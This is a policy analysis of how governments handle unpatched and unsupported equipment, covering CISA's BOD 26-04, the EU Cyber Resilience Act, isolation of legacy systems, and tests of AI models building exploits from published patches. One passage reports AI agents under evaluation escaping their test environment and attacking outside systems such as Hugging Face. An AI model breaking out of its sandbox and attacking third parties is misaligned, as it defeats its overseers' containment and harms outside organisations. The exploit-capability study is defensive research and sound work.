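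Enforcement has changed less. Under BOD 22-01, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. BOD 26-04 adds no penalties. CISA will send a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the head of OMB and the National Cyber Director, so an agency that falls behind mainly risks embarrassment.

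### What CISA said about AI

In the directive, CISA wrote cautiously that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between a patch's release and possible exploitation. Butera was blunter, telling reporters that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, he and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser at CISA, argued in a blog post published with the directive that AI was vastly increasing the pace at which people find flaws, and that defenders were already struggling to keep up. That struggle is a reason to rank flaws with or without AI.

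Eight days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed the executive order that called for such directives, and CISA wrote that BOD 26-04 advanced the order's priorities. But CISA had already discussed the shorter deadlines with several agencies, so it had probably started work on them before Trump signed the order.

When asked to respond to AI, CISA chose ranked patching instead of extending the removal duty in BOD 26-02 from edge devices to all unsupported equipment. This is some evidence that officials who take the AI threat seriously do not think it forces general retirement. The evidence is not very strong, because agencies were already under orders to remove the most exposed devices and CISA may have thought that was enough for now.

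AI could also undermine the ranking itself. An agency can defer a flaw only if attackers can't reliably automate its exploitation, and that may change as AI agents learn to do work that used to need a person. If attackers could reliably automate the exploitation of every flaw, those now waiting for an upgrade would get 60-day deadlines, and half of the combinations in the table that now get 14 days would get three. Agencies would lose most of the time that ranking saves them. CISA has committed to reviewing the deadlines every fiscal year and to studying whether advances by attackers call for shorter ones. It would also need to keep the automation ratings up to date.

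### Whether agencies can keep up

Ranking saves time only if few flaws land in the top tier. According to CyberScoop, Butera said that when CISA analysed one large agency, 1% of its flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. AFCEA gives the same figures as though they covered all federal agencies, but one agency's results may not hold for others. An agency with many public websites, for example, would probably have a larger share of urgent flaws.

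According to Tenable, CISA was counting "vulnerability instances", so one flaw on 500 laptops would count 500 times. An agency with a million instances would then have 10,000 in the top tier. That is far more manageable than a million, but still many urgent repairs if they arrive in bursts.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. He said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today, CyberScoop reported. Butera disagrees, and said CISA had decided against a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. The 1% figure doesn't settle this, because even a tiny share of all flaws can give staff a new emergency every week.

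Agencies also need answers to the four questions before they can use the table. CISA wrote in the directive that it publishes its three answers for every CVE record. But Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, calculated that CISA's ratings covered only 45.8% of records when the directive came out. He notes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that agencies would have to judge automation and impact by hand for the rest. VulnCheck sells its own ratings, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. The gap still matters because, when an exposed machine has a flaw with no known attacks, those two judgements decide whether the deadline is three days or 60.

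Each agency is responsible for determining which of its machines are exposed. Many had made it harder for CISA to help by blocking the internet addresses from which it scans federal networks, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). CISA told them to unblock the addresses immediately and gave them 180 days to set up a process for continuously identifying and labelling every machine that outsiders can reach.

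The same 180 days end on 7 December 2026, when agencies must start meeting the deadlines in the table. FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by that date. CISA already sets short deadlines for flaws under attack, as it did with NetScaler in August. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that agencies had two days to fix PHP flaws that could let attackers take over government web servers without a password. Agencies have therefore had some practice with KEV flaws, but from December they must also rank and fix all the flaws with no known attacks, which is a much bigger sorting job.

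CISA enters this period without Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its vulnerability response and helped oversee its tracking of software flaws. She planned to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### When there is no patch

Ranking patches doesn't help with a flaw that has no patch. CISA's definition of remediation allows for this case, since an agency can eliminate a flaw by patching, by decommissioning the system or by "another action". The time allowed for remediation can also start when no patch is available, because an agency may identify a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, or years after the vendor stopped issuing fixes.

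Suppose the firewall with the login flaw is unsupported and attackers are already exploiting it. The agency has three days. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* found that taking a machine off the internet could lengthen the deadline for 76.7% of the flaws CISA has rated. This one isn't among them, because KEV flaws that attackers can automate and that give total control have a three-day deadline on internal machines too. The agency has to switch the firewall off or eliminate the flaw otherwise, perhaps by disabling the login page if the device can work without it. For flaws like this one in unsupported equipment, the patching directive works much like a removal order, applied one flaw at a time.

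The agency might be able to comply without fixing the flaw. Where the table requires an intrusion check, CISA wrote that the agency must complete "remediation or mitigation action" within three days. A mitigation can leave the flaw in place, so the agency could argue that a strict filter in front of the firewall is enough. CISA did not use this wording for three-day deadlines that come without an intrusion check, but it probably did not mean to be more lenient about flaws that attackers are using than about flaws they aren't. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA intends to keep updating the implementation guidance it issued with the directive, so it could clarify the point there.

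If nobody has attacked the flaw yet, disconnecting the firewall extends the agency's deadline from three days to 60. The agency still has to eliminate the flaw by then, and if the vendor won't patch it, that probably means replacing the firewall. Sixty days is a reasonable time to buy and install a new firewall, but it may be too short to replace a system that many others depend on.

The table also applies only to flaws with a CVE number, so it would not have covered the Broadcom Wi-Fi flaw that became public in October with neither a patch nor a CVE record. Obscure old products may have many flaws that nobody has found or recorded, so they can look safer on an agency's dashboard than they are. AI should uncover more of these flaws. Each new record for an unsupported product would then set a deadline that the agency could not meet by patching, and the agency might find it easier to replace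 the product than to keep looking for workarounds.

The directive is much less strict about internal systems. If the old payroll server is unsupported and has a flaw that attackers can't exploit automatically and aren't known to exploit, the agency can leave the flaw until the next major upgrade or rebuild. If the vendor has stopped developing the product, that upgrade may never come, and the agency could comply with the directive for years without fixing the flaw. The danger depends mostly on how hard it is for an intruder elsewhere on the network to reach the server.

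## The case for isolating old systems and keeping them in use

Owners can often make a server harder to reach. An agency that can neither patch nor replace its old payroll system can disconnect it from the internet and from most of the agency's own network, and keep using it. The flaws remain, but far fewer attackers can reach them. Isolation matters most to operators of industrial plants, hospitals and core government software, many of whom can't patch quickly or replace equipment soon.

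### Why some owners can't replace equipment quickly

Operational technology typically lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary IT, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Many of these systems run operating systems that vendors no longer patch. When a patch exists, both the vendor and the plant's owner need to test it, and engineers have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. They may also have to revalidate the system, proving again that it works as intended. A three-day deadline like the strictest one in BOD 26-04 could pass before the outage began.

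The rules are tighter for safety systems, which shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. In chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities, these systems must meet the international standard IEC 61511. Under NIST's guide, any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable, so an engineer can't replace an old safety controller just because its software has flaws.

Stopping production is expensive too. In CSO Online's *The OT security time bomb* (2026), a security specialist recalls an unpatched Windows XP computer that controlled part of a production line making "millions in value every day". Everyone knew about the risk, but nobody would touch the machine while it worked. If the line made $2 million of goods a day, a five-day shutdown would delay or lose $10 million of output, far more than the price of a new computer. This is one person's account of one plant, but it shows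 why managers put off replacing old machines.

Medical equipment can last even longer. According to TechTarget, the FBI noted in *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022) that hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. Manufacturers may support the software for the device's whole life or for only a couple of months.

Removing a legacy medical device can harm patients. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), written for the US Food and Drug Administration, warns that poorer hospitals may have to choose between using an insecure device and not offering the treatment. Hospitals that can afford a replacement have to retrain staff and change their procedures. They may also transfer the risk by selling the old device to a smaller hospital that is less able to protect it.

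Leaving devices exposed can harm patients as well. 24x7's *Hospitals Reject More Medical Devices, Cybersecurity Index Finds* describes a survey by the security company RunSafe Security in which about 24% of healthcare organisations reported attacks or exploited flaws involving medical devices. Of those incidents, 80% disrupted care. The survey covered medical devices in general, so it can't show how much of the disruption came from old ones.

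Eight of the 11 federal systems that the GAO ranked as most in need of modernisation use outdated programming languages. Core government software is hard to replace because an agency can't, for example, switch off the system that processes tax returns until a new one correctly reproduces decades of rules. Banks have a similar problem with old mainframe software. But these systems usually sit deep inside a network, where they are easier to isolate.

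### Cutting and narrowing the connections

The simplest measure is to take the system off the internet. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for network defenders from New Zealand's NCSC, calls reducing internet exposure one of the most effective ways to cut the number of exploits aimed at an organisation, especially for legacy systems and operational technology. Many industrial systems were originally isolated, and their owners connected them later for remote access and to share data with the office. Disconnecting them means giving up those conveniences.

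An infected office laptop can sometimes reach a system that is off the internet, and physical isolation removes that route too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance written with partner agencies, calls physical isolation the most effective form of protection. To meet its standard, vital systems must share no connection or infrastructure with the rest of the organisation, including switches, storage and login servers. A plant with its own cables would still fail if a head-office server checked its operators' passwords, and the operators might be unable to log in once someone cut the link.

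The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a goal for operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The US version, which CISA announced in May 2026, isn't binding, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). Both programmes are meant to keep services running through a crisis, not to prolong the life of old equipment. But a plant that can run disconnected for three months could probably keep its most vulnerable machines disconnected for much longer.

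Isolation creates its own risks. Staff have to carry data in on USB sticks, which may be infected, and the computer that scans the sticks may miss updates. Isolated systems also tend to fall behind on patches, even when patches exist. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that complete isolation may not be feasible for organisations that depend on internet-facing services or have many scattered sites.

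Those organisations can divide the network instead, for example so that only a few finance computers can reach the payroll server. They can do this cheaply by creating virtual networks (VLANs) on their existing switches. The Australian Signals Directorate considers this "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from the rest and accepts it only as an interim step. An intruder who takes control of a switch can change its settings to remove the barrier. Separate switches cost more, but the barrier between them can't be removed by changing a setting.

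A one-way link, or data diode, suits a system that only needs to send data out. A pumping station could report its water levels to head office through hardware that physically can't carry anything back. That also rules out remote repairs. Many programs expect a reply to each message, so a badly planned diode can break the system.

If an old system needs traffic in both directions, its owner can put a filter in front of it. If the payroll server had the same login flaw as the firewall in the earlier examples, the filter could drop overlong login requests before they reached it. Somebody has to know about a flaw to write a rule that blocks it, so the filter wouldn't stop an attacker who had used AI to find a different flaw and kept it secret. UK NCSC (2026) recommends a stricter filter called a protocol gateway, which translates and inspects traffic before it reaches the old device. If the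 gateway passes only the few commands the device needs, it can block attacks on flaws nobody has reported. It can't help much when a permitted command is itself harmful, such as an order to open a valve at the wrong moment.

### What isolation buys, and for how long

Some invented figures illustrate how AI changes the value of a barrier. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance each year of getting into a hospital's office network, and then a 10% chance of crossing the barrier to an old scanner. Assume anyone who reaches the scanner can take control of it. The risk of a takeover is 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. If AI doubles both chances, the risk rises to 8% a year, or about 57% over ten years.

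Doubling the number of flaws in the scanner changes neither result, because in the model one flaw is already enough for an attacker. Isolation therefore protects well against AI's effect on old equipment, but it makes the barrier and the surrounding network more important, and both need patches too. At 8% a year, an owner who replaces the scanner after two years faces a total risk of about 15%, so isolation is much safer as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

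Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 mitigations and rated the isolation of unpatchable systems "weak" because they found only official advice and no study measuring how many break-ins isolation prevents in practice. That rating doesn't mean isolation fails, since a physically disconnected machine is harder to attack over a network.

They rated compartmentalisation, which divides a system so that a break-in to one part doesn't expose the others, as "moderate". Their main evidence is Site Isolation, a feature of the Chrome browser that keeps websites apart so that a malicious page can't read another site's data. It covers 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site access another's data, and reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. This is good evidence that internal barriers can work, but Chrome's developers had the source code and could redesign the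 program. Adding barriers to an existing system takes separate engineering work for each component, and a hospital can't rebuild a scanner's software.

None of the evidence Lbath and colleagues found came from tests against AI attackers, but they do describe one relevant incident. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a good reason to be suspicious of barriers made only of software, although a test environment differs from a factory network.

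Isolation also works only if owners do it. Satish Kumar Allani, who managed hospital infrastructure for four years, writes in *Medical Device Defence* that when a device can't be patched, staff usually file an exception to the patching rules and leave it on the network with no segmentation or other controls, and the exception becomes permanent. One manager's experience can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that a rule allowing owners to isolate equipment instead of removing it would need inspections, because without them many owners would do neither.

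### The Australian and New Zealand advice

Australian and New Zealand officials treat isolation and replacement as alternatives, at least for the short term. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) warned Australian government agencies that frontier AI "accelerates the consequences of" legacy systems. An annex from the Australian Signals Directorate urged agencies to replace or isolate legacy IT, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. New Zealand adapted the advisory for its own agencies in June, according to its NCSC's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026).

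New Zealand's NCSC, in its action plan *Frontier AI*, tells organisations to "replace or isolate legacy systems where operationally possible". This gives operators a lot of freedom, because the plan sets no date and lets them decide what is possible. But it lists the action under the heading "Replace" and calls for compensating controls and extra monitoring of these systems "until they can be decommissioned or replaced". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave company boards the same advice in August. The UK NCSC, writing with CISA and other agencies from several countries, also wants owners to treat segmentation as temporary and set a timeline for replacing the equipment.

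None of these agencies recommends keeping unsupported equipment indefinitely. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) called unsupported systems "strategic liabilities" in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies' advice differs from BOD 26-02 mainly in letting owners choose when to retire the equipment. That is reasonable for a refinery that shuts down for maintenance only every few years, but it also lets a less careful owner put off retirement indefinitely.

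### Why this doesn't rescue old edge devices

The main objection to isolation is that it can't protect an edge device, which has to be reachable from the internet. Any filter placed in front of an old VPN gateway becomes the new edge device, and a filter secure enough for that position would cost the owner most of the price of a replacement.

The UK NCSC goes further and advises owners to treat obsolete products as untrusted and not to use them "to implement security controls". A firewall is a security control, so on this advice an unsupported one should not be used even if it still works. Australia is also stricter about exposed equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises organisations to identify their internet-facing services every day and promptly remove or replace those without vendor support, with compensating controls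 only as an interim measure.

This objection is convincing, but it doesn't weaken the case for isolating internal systems. Removing old edge devices makes it safer to keep old equipment elsewhere. If an unsupported firewall guards the network around a 15-year-old plant controller, an attacker who exploits the firewall may reach the controller. Replacing the firewall costs much less than replacing the plant and restores the barrier. BOD 26-02 fits this approach fairly well, since it orders edge devices, but not operational technology, out of service. The argument for isolation therefore counts against extending the directive to all unsupported equipment, but not against the directive itself.

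### Can AI keep old software alive?

Owners could keep more old equipment in use, including edge devices, if someone continued to fix its flaws. Paid extended support, as with IBM's mainframes, is the simplest way to arrange this, though the owner still has to test and install each fix. In operational technology, often only one vendor can provide support, so an owner whose vendor refuses may be unable to get it elsewhere.

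Third parties can sometimes write patches instead. NIST warns that industrial vendors may withdraw support if a customer installs outside software without permission. This matters little if the vendor has already stopped supporting the product, but an old controller may be part of a larger system that the vendor still supports. An outside patch, like an official one, could also require the plant to revalidate the system.

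AI could make this work much cheaper. One promising use is backporting, or adapting a fix for a new version of a program to work in an older one. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers accepted all the backports submitted from an AI agent called PortGPT. In another programme, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches. The researchers rate AI-written patches with human review as "moderately" supported. Human review still matters because a language model working alone introduced new flaws in one benchmark test.

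These results come from software whose source code is available. An agency that owns the code of an old COBOL system could use AI in the same way, with programmers checking its output. But the UK NCSC advises treating even up-to-date software as obsolete if it depends on an obsolete operating system, so fixing the agency's own program wouldn't be enough if the vendor no longer supported the operating system it runs on.

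Routers, firewalls and medical devices are harder to fix, because most run firmware, built-in software whose source code the manufacturer keeps private. AI agents can work out some of what this software does from its compiled code, and might find a faulty login check and write a replacement. The owner then has to install the new code, but many devices accept only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, which nobody can produce without the manufacturer's secret key. Devices without this protection may have too little memory for the fix. The owner also needs a spare device for testing, because a mistake could stop a firewall from starting or make an infusion pump give the wrong dose.

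Manufacturers face far fewer of these obstacles. They have the source code and the signing key, and have often already fixed the same flaw in a newer model. If AI makes backporting cheap, they could support old products for longer at modest cost, though they would still have to pay for testing and would sell fewer replacements.

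## The case for placing the duty on manufacturers and buyers

The law could require manufacturers to keep patching old products. Manufacturers decide when support ends, which is often years before the equipment wears out, and many buyers don't know the date when they buy it. On this view, unsupported equipment results from the terms of sale, so governments should regulate those terms instead of waiting for the equipment to age and then ordering its owners to remove it.

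Another argument for placing the duty on manufacturers is scale. If 100,000 people own the same router, one patch from its maker can fix a flaw in every unit, while a removal order means 100,000 separate purchases.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The most ambitious law of this kind is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and applies to any company that sells such products in the EU, wherever it is based. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027.

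From then on, a manufacturer must set a support period for each product and deal with its flaws until that period ends. Security updates must generally be free. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, given what users can reasonably expect, what the product is for and any other EU law on its lifetime. The manufacturer may also consider how long competitors support similar products and suppliers support the main components.

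The period must be at least five years, or equal to the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. The regulation's example of a product with a shorter period is a contact-tracing app for a pandemic.

Five years is therefore a minimum, not a default, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out. The regulation lists routers, modems and switches among the products that people often use for longer, and notes that industrial control systems often last much longer still. But the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* add that manufacturers don't have to match the expected period of use, because they can weigh the other factors too. A company that expects its router to last ten years could probably defend eight years of support, but would have more trouble defending five.

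National authorities can ask a manufacturer how it chose the support period. The Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if market data suggest that its support periods are too short. A manufacturer that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also addresses the confusion over dates that Harband and Roguski described. When customers buy a product, they must be able to see the month and year its support ends, and the product must display a notice when that date arrives, if this is technically feasible. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. The owner of a neglected router can then still install its old patches, though these won't fix flaws found after support ended.

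The manufacturer mostly decides what happens after that date. A recital, which explains the law's purpose but creates no duty, suggests that manufacturers consider releasing the source code to the public or to another company willing to maintain the product. Releasing the code would remove one obstacle to maintaining old devices with AI-written patches. The recital doesn't mention the signing keys that many devices also require.

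### Products sold before December 2027

The support-period rules don't apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Each unit is "placed on the market" when it is first supplied, so a router that reaches a distributor in November 2027 is exempt even if a shop sells it in 2028. An identical router that the manufacturer first supplies in January 2028 is covered. The age of the design doesn't matter, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance.

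Modifying an old product does little to close this gap. Orrick explains that substantially modifying a product from before the deadline doesn't oblige anyone to bring the whole product into line with the Act. If the product is already covered, the manufacturer must reassess the support period after such a modification but need not restart or extend it.

The reporting duties also apply to older products. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

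Lewis Silkin notes that these duties cover products already in use and continue after support ends. If a manufacturer learns in 2027 that criminals are hijacking a router it sold in 2012, it must report the attacks and warn the owners, but it doesn't have to write a patch. The warning may never reach people who didn't register the router or have forgotten they own it.

The 24-hour deadline may also be hard to enforce. ENISA's reporting platform opened without a way to record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. Manufacturers have to use their own records to prove when they became aware.

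The dates could still change, but there is little sign that they will. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is non-binding and changed neither the duties nor the deadlines. The Digital Omnibus, a larger package, would simplify several EU digital laws, including rules on reporting cyber incidents. The member states' governments agreed their position on it on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that disagreements within the largest political group had paused the European Parliament's work on it. The package seems unlikely to affect support periods, because the Cyber Resilience Act isn't among the 13 laws it would change, according to BILL's automated summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

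### A router sold in 2028

Suppose a small firm buys a new router in January 2028 and uses it for ten years, but the manufacturer supports it for only the first five. The router then gets no patches from January 2033 until the firm unplugs it in January 2038.

If people find four exploitable flaws a year, as in the earlier firewall calculation, the router has about 20 unpatched flaws by the end. Eight years of support would reduce that to about eight, and ten years to almost none, provided the firm installed the updates. The Act should help with installation too, because it generally requires consumer products to install security updates automatically unless the user turns this off, but it does not require this of equipment for professional networks.

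If people find an average of one exploitable flaw per decade in an obscure router, the chance that they find at least one during the five years without support is about 39%. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, that chance rises to about 99%. Longer support therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets better at finding flaws.

The firm would get fewer years of patches if it bought late. In an example from the Commission's FAQs, a manufacturer supplies 10,000 units in January 2028 with support until January 2033. A distributor that still has some left on that date is allowed to keep selling them. A firm that bought one in January 2032 and used it for ten years would get patches for only the first year. It could see the end date before paying, so a careful buyer could refuse or ask for a discount.

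If the manufacturer supplies more identical units in 2030, it must set a support period for those as well. If that period is also five years, the manufacturer would be writing patches until 2035. Those patches would probably work on the 2028 routers too, but the manufacturer would have no duty to let their owners install them.

### Requiring a date without a minimum

Britain has a lighter rule. Since April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, manufacturers of connected consumer products have had to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, including its end date. The rule sets no minimum length, so a manufacturer could comply by publishing a commitment to one year of updates for the router in the example.

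In the United States, Consumer Reports and other advocacy groups proposed a model law on end-of-life disclosure in 2025, and Massachusetts legislators introduced a similar bill that year. The model law would require manufacturers to tell buyers how long support will last and warn owners when it is about to end. It would also require internet providers to replace unsupported routers that they had supplied to customers. The replacement duty is closer to a removal order, but it falls on a company that knows where the routers are and can send new ones.

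Disclosure works by letting buyers compare products. If one router costs €80 with two years of support and another costs €100 with five, the second costs half as much per supported year. Without published support dates, the cheaper one looks like the better buy, and a manufacturer that offers longer support gets little reward for it. The EU's minimum support period is meant for the many people who will still buy the €80 router when the dates are published, including some whose devices will later be hijacked and used to harm others.

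### A US router ban that nearly cut off updates

US policy on foreign-made routers shows that a government can also shorten support by accident. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List of equipment it treats as a national security risk. This barred new foreign-made models from the US market. Duffy, Slack and colleagues explain in *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* that people could keep using the routers they owned, and shops could keep selling models the FCC had already authorised.

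The listing would also have stopped those older models from receiving software updates. The FCC waived this restriction, but only until 1 March 2027, after which a router would have needed special approval for updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026). Many routers would have lost support that day, even though their manufacturers were still willing to patch them.

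On 8 May the FCC postponed the cutoff for software updates to foreign-made routers until at least 1 January 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*, 2026). Its engineering office mainly cited the dangers of unsupported hardware (CE Pro, *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029*, 2026). The new waiver also allows some security fixes that reduce a router's certified performance, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

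The waiver mostly postpones the problem. If a US shop sells one of these older foreign-made models in January 2028 with a promise of five years' support, the waiver guarantees only about one year in which the manufacturer can legally provide it. A minimum support period would achieve little if another rule made the updates illegal.

### What buyers can demand

Large buyers can get longer support without a new law by refusing to buy products that don't have it. The Cyber Resilience Act stops EU member states from adding their own security requirements for selling products in areas it already covers, but it lets any public or private buyer set stricter terms for what it purchases. A hospital could, for example, require 15 years of patches for a scanner and turn down suppliers that offer ten.

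OMB's Circular A-130, the policy behind BOD 26-02, makes each agency, as owner, responsible for phasing out its unsupported systems. That duty should also influence what the agency buys, because it will soon have to budget for replacing a product with little support left.

NIST's baselines, the standard sets of security controls for federal systems, require agencies to replace unsupported components or find another source of support, but don't require them to plan replacements in advance. SANS notes that NIST's full catalogue of controls includes one on planning regular technology refreshes, but that it isn't in any of the baselines.

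BOD 26-02 gives agencies a stronger financial reason to consider how long a device will be supported before they buy it. Once they have to remove edge devices by the date support ends, they can't use a device for longer than its manufacturer supports it. Suppose one firewall costs $10,000 and has three years of support left, while another costs $12,000 and has eight. The first costs about $3,300 per usable year and the second $1,500. An agency that could keep either firewall until it broke might choose the cheaper one, but an agency that must obey the directive should choose the second. Removal orders can therefore create demand for longer support, which manufacturers may then offer to everyone.

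BOD 26-04 also works through contracts. It doesn't bind federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts and make sure that companies running or supporting agency systems allow the agencies to comply. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, Wiley expects contracting officers to start writing the new requirements into contracts. The requirements set deadlines for fixing flaws, and a contractor that promises a fix within three days takes a large risk if it relies on equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. Wiley considers the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", so some contractors may charge more or decide not to bid.

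Cloud companies face a firmer demand. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued BOD 26-04, FedRAMP brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan disclosed to all agencies. FedRAMP says it will then revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

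That is a more serious penalty than agencies face for missing the same deadlines, because a provider without certification could lose its federal customers. BOD 26-02 exempts cloud services that agencies buy through FedRAMP's marketplace, so a provider can keep an unsupported router in its data centre without breaking that directive. It still has to respond to the router's flaws.

The new rules already account for some of what AI might do. FedRAMP tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. If AI agents make more exploits automatable, a provider that follows this rule won't have to wait for an updated rating. But a provider can also respond by making a flaw unreachable from the internet, so even FedRAMP's rules don't always require it to replace the device.

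### Old stock, higher prices and ignored dates

Rules on new sales do nothing to patch equipment already installed. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require routers to have a support period until December 2027, and one supplied the month before could stay in use until 2037 without any guarantee of patches. Supporters can reply that it is best to start now because every year of delay adds more such equipment. That is a good argument for the Act, but governments would still need to rely on isolation, removal or government-funded replacement for existing equipment, such as a router from 2011.

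Manufacturers will also pass on at least some of the cost of longer support, and the cost per unit depends on how many units they sell. Suppose it costs €500,000 a year to keep patching one model. Five more years of support would cost €12.50 per unit for a router that sold 200,000 units, much less than a new router, and €500 per unit for an industrial controller that sold 5,000. For specialised equipment, a long compulsory support period could raise prices noticeably or lead a manufacturer to leave the market. The Act partly allows for this by requiring proportionality when a manufacturer sets the period.

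AI could raise or lower manufacturers' support costs. Cheaper backporting would lower them. But if AI doubles the number of flaws people find, manufacturers will have twice as many to fix, and some will choose the shortest support period they can defend.

A manufacturer can also go out of business before the support period ends. The Act requires it to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes, but nobody has to take over the patching. Large buyers, unlike households, can negotiate for the supplier to deposit its source code and signing keys with a third party, which releases them if the supplier fails.

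Even when everything works as intended, publishing an end date for support doesn't take a device out of use. In January 2033 the small firm's router may display a notice that support has ended, but it will keep working if the firm ignores the notice. The Act doesn't require the firm to replace it, and the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant product only during the support period.

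Published dates would still make removal easier to organise. If every manufacturer stated a month and year at the time of sale, an owner could record it in an inventory and budget for a replacement years ahead, without needing a list like the one CISA compiled for BOD 26-02. A government ordering old devices out of service could use the same date as its deadline, and owners would have known the date since they bought the device.

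## How quickly AI finds flaws and builds exploits in tests

There were already reasons to remove legacy systems, patch them faster, isolate them or extend their support before AI. How much more urgent AI makes these measures depends partly on how well it can find and exploit flaws in real software, which researchers have tested in laboratories. The tests measure different things, so their results need careful reading. Some measure whether a model can crash a program using a flaw that the vendor has already patched, while others measure whether it can take control of the program or find flaws that nobody has reported.

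### Exploits from published patches

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the most detailed test of how fast AI can turn a patch into an attack. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several models recent patches for Firefox and Windows and timed their attempts to build exploits.

The Firefox test used 18 flaws that Mozilla had fixed in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Each model received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and didn't receive the security advisory or the original finder's proof of concept.

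The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data. Microsoft keeps the source code private, so the models worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a comparison of the versions before and after the patch, and Microsoft's short public advisory. An attacker could have had all of this on the day the patch was released.

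The researchers switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the models gave in these tests. Each model had three tries at each flaw. To count as a working exploit, a Firefox attack had to read a secret file that code from a web page can't normally reach, and a Windows attack had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table compares Mythos Preview with the most successful public model in the study.

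| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes, out of 18 flaws | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashes, out of 21 flaws | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Windows crash after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200, but these crashes were not exploits. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. On Firefox, the first crash took about 12 minutes, the first exploit just under an hour, and all eight exploits roughly 12 hours.

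These times somewhat overstate the AI's speed. Xiao and colleagues used the fastest of the three tries and timed each flaw separately, so an attacker would have to run many attempts at once to match the totals. But even if the real times were three times as long, exploits would still be ready before most owners had patched. Under Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, a patch typically takes seven days to go out to 90% of an organisation's devices, which don't have to restart until day 11.

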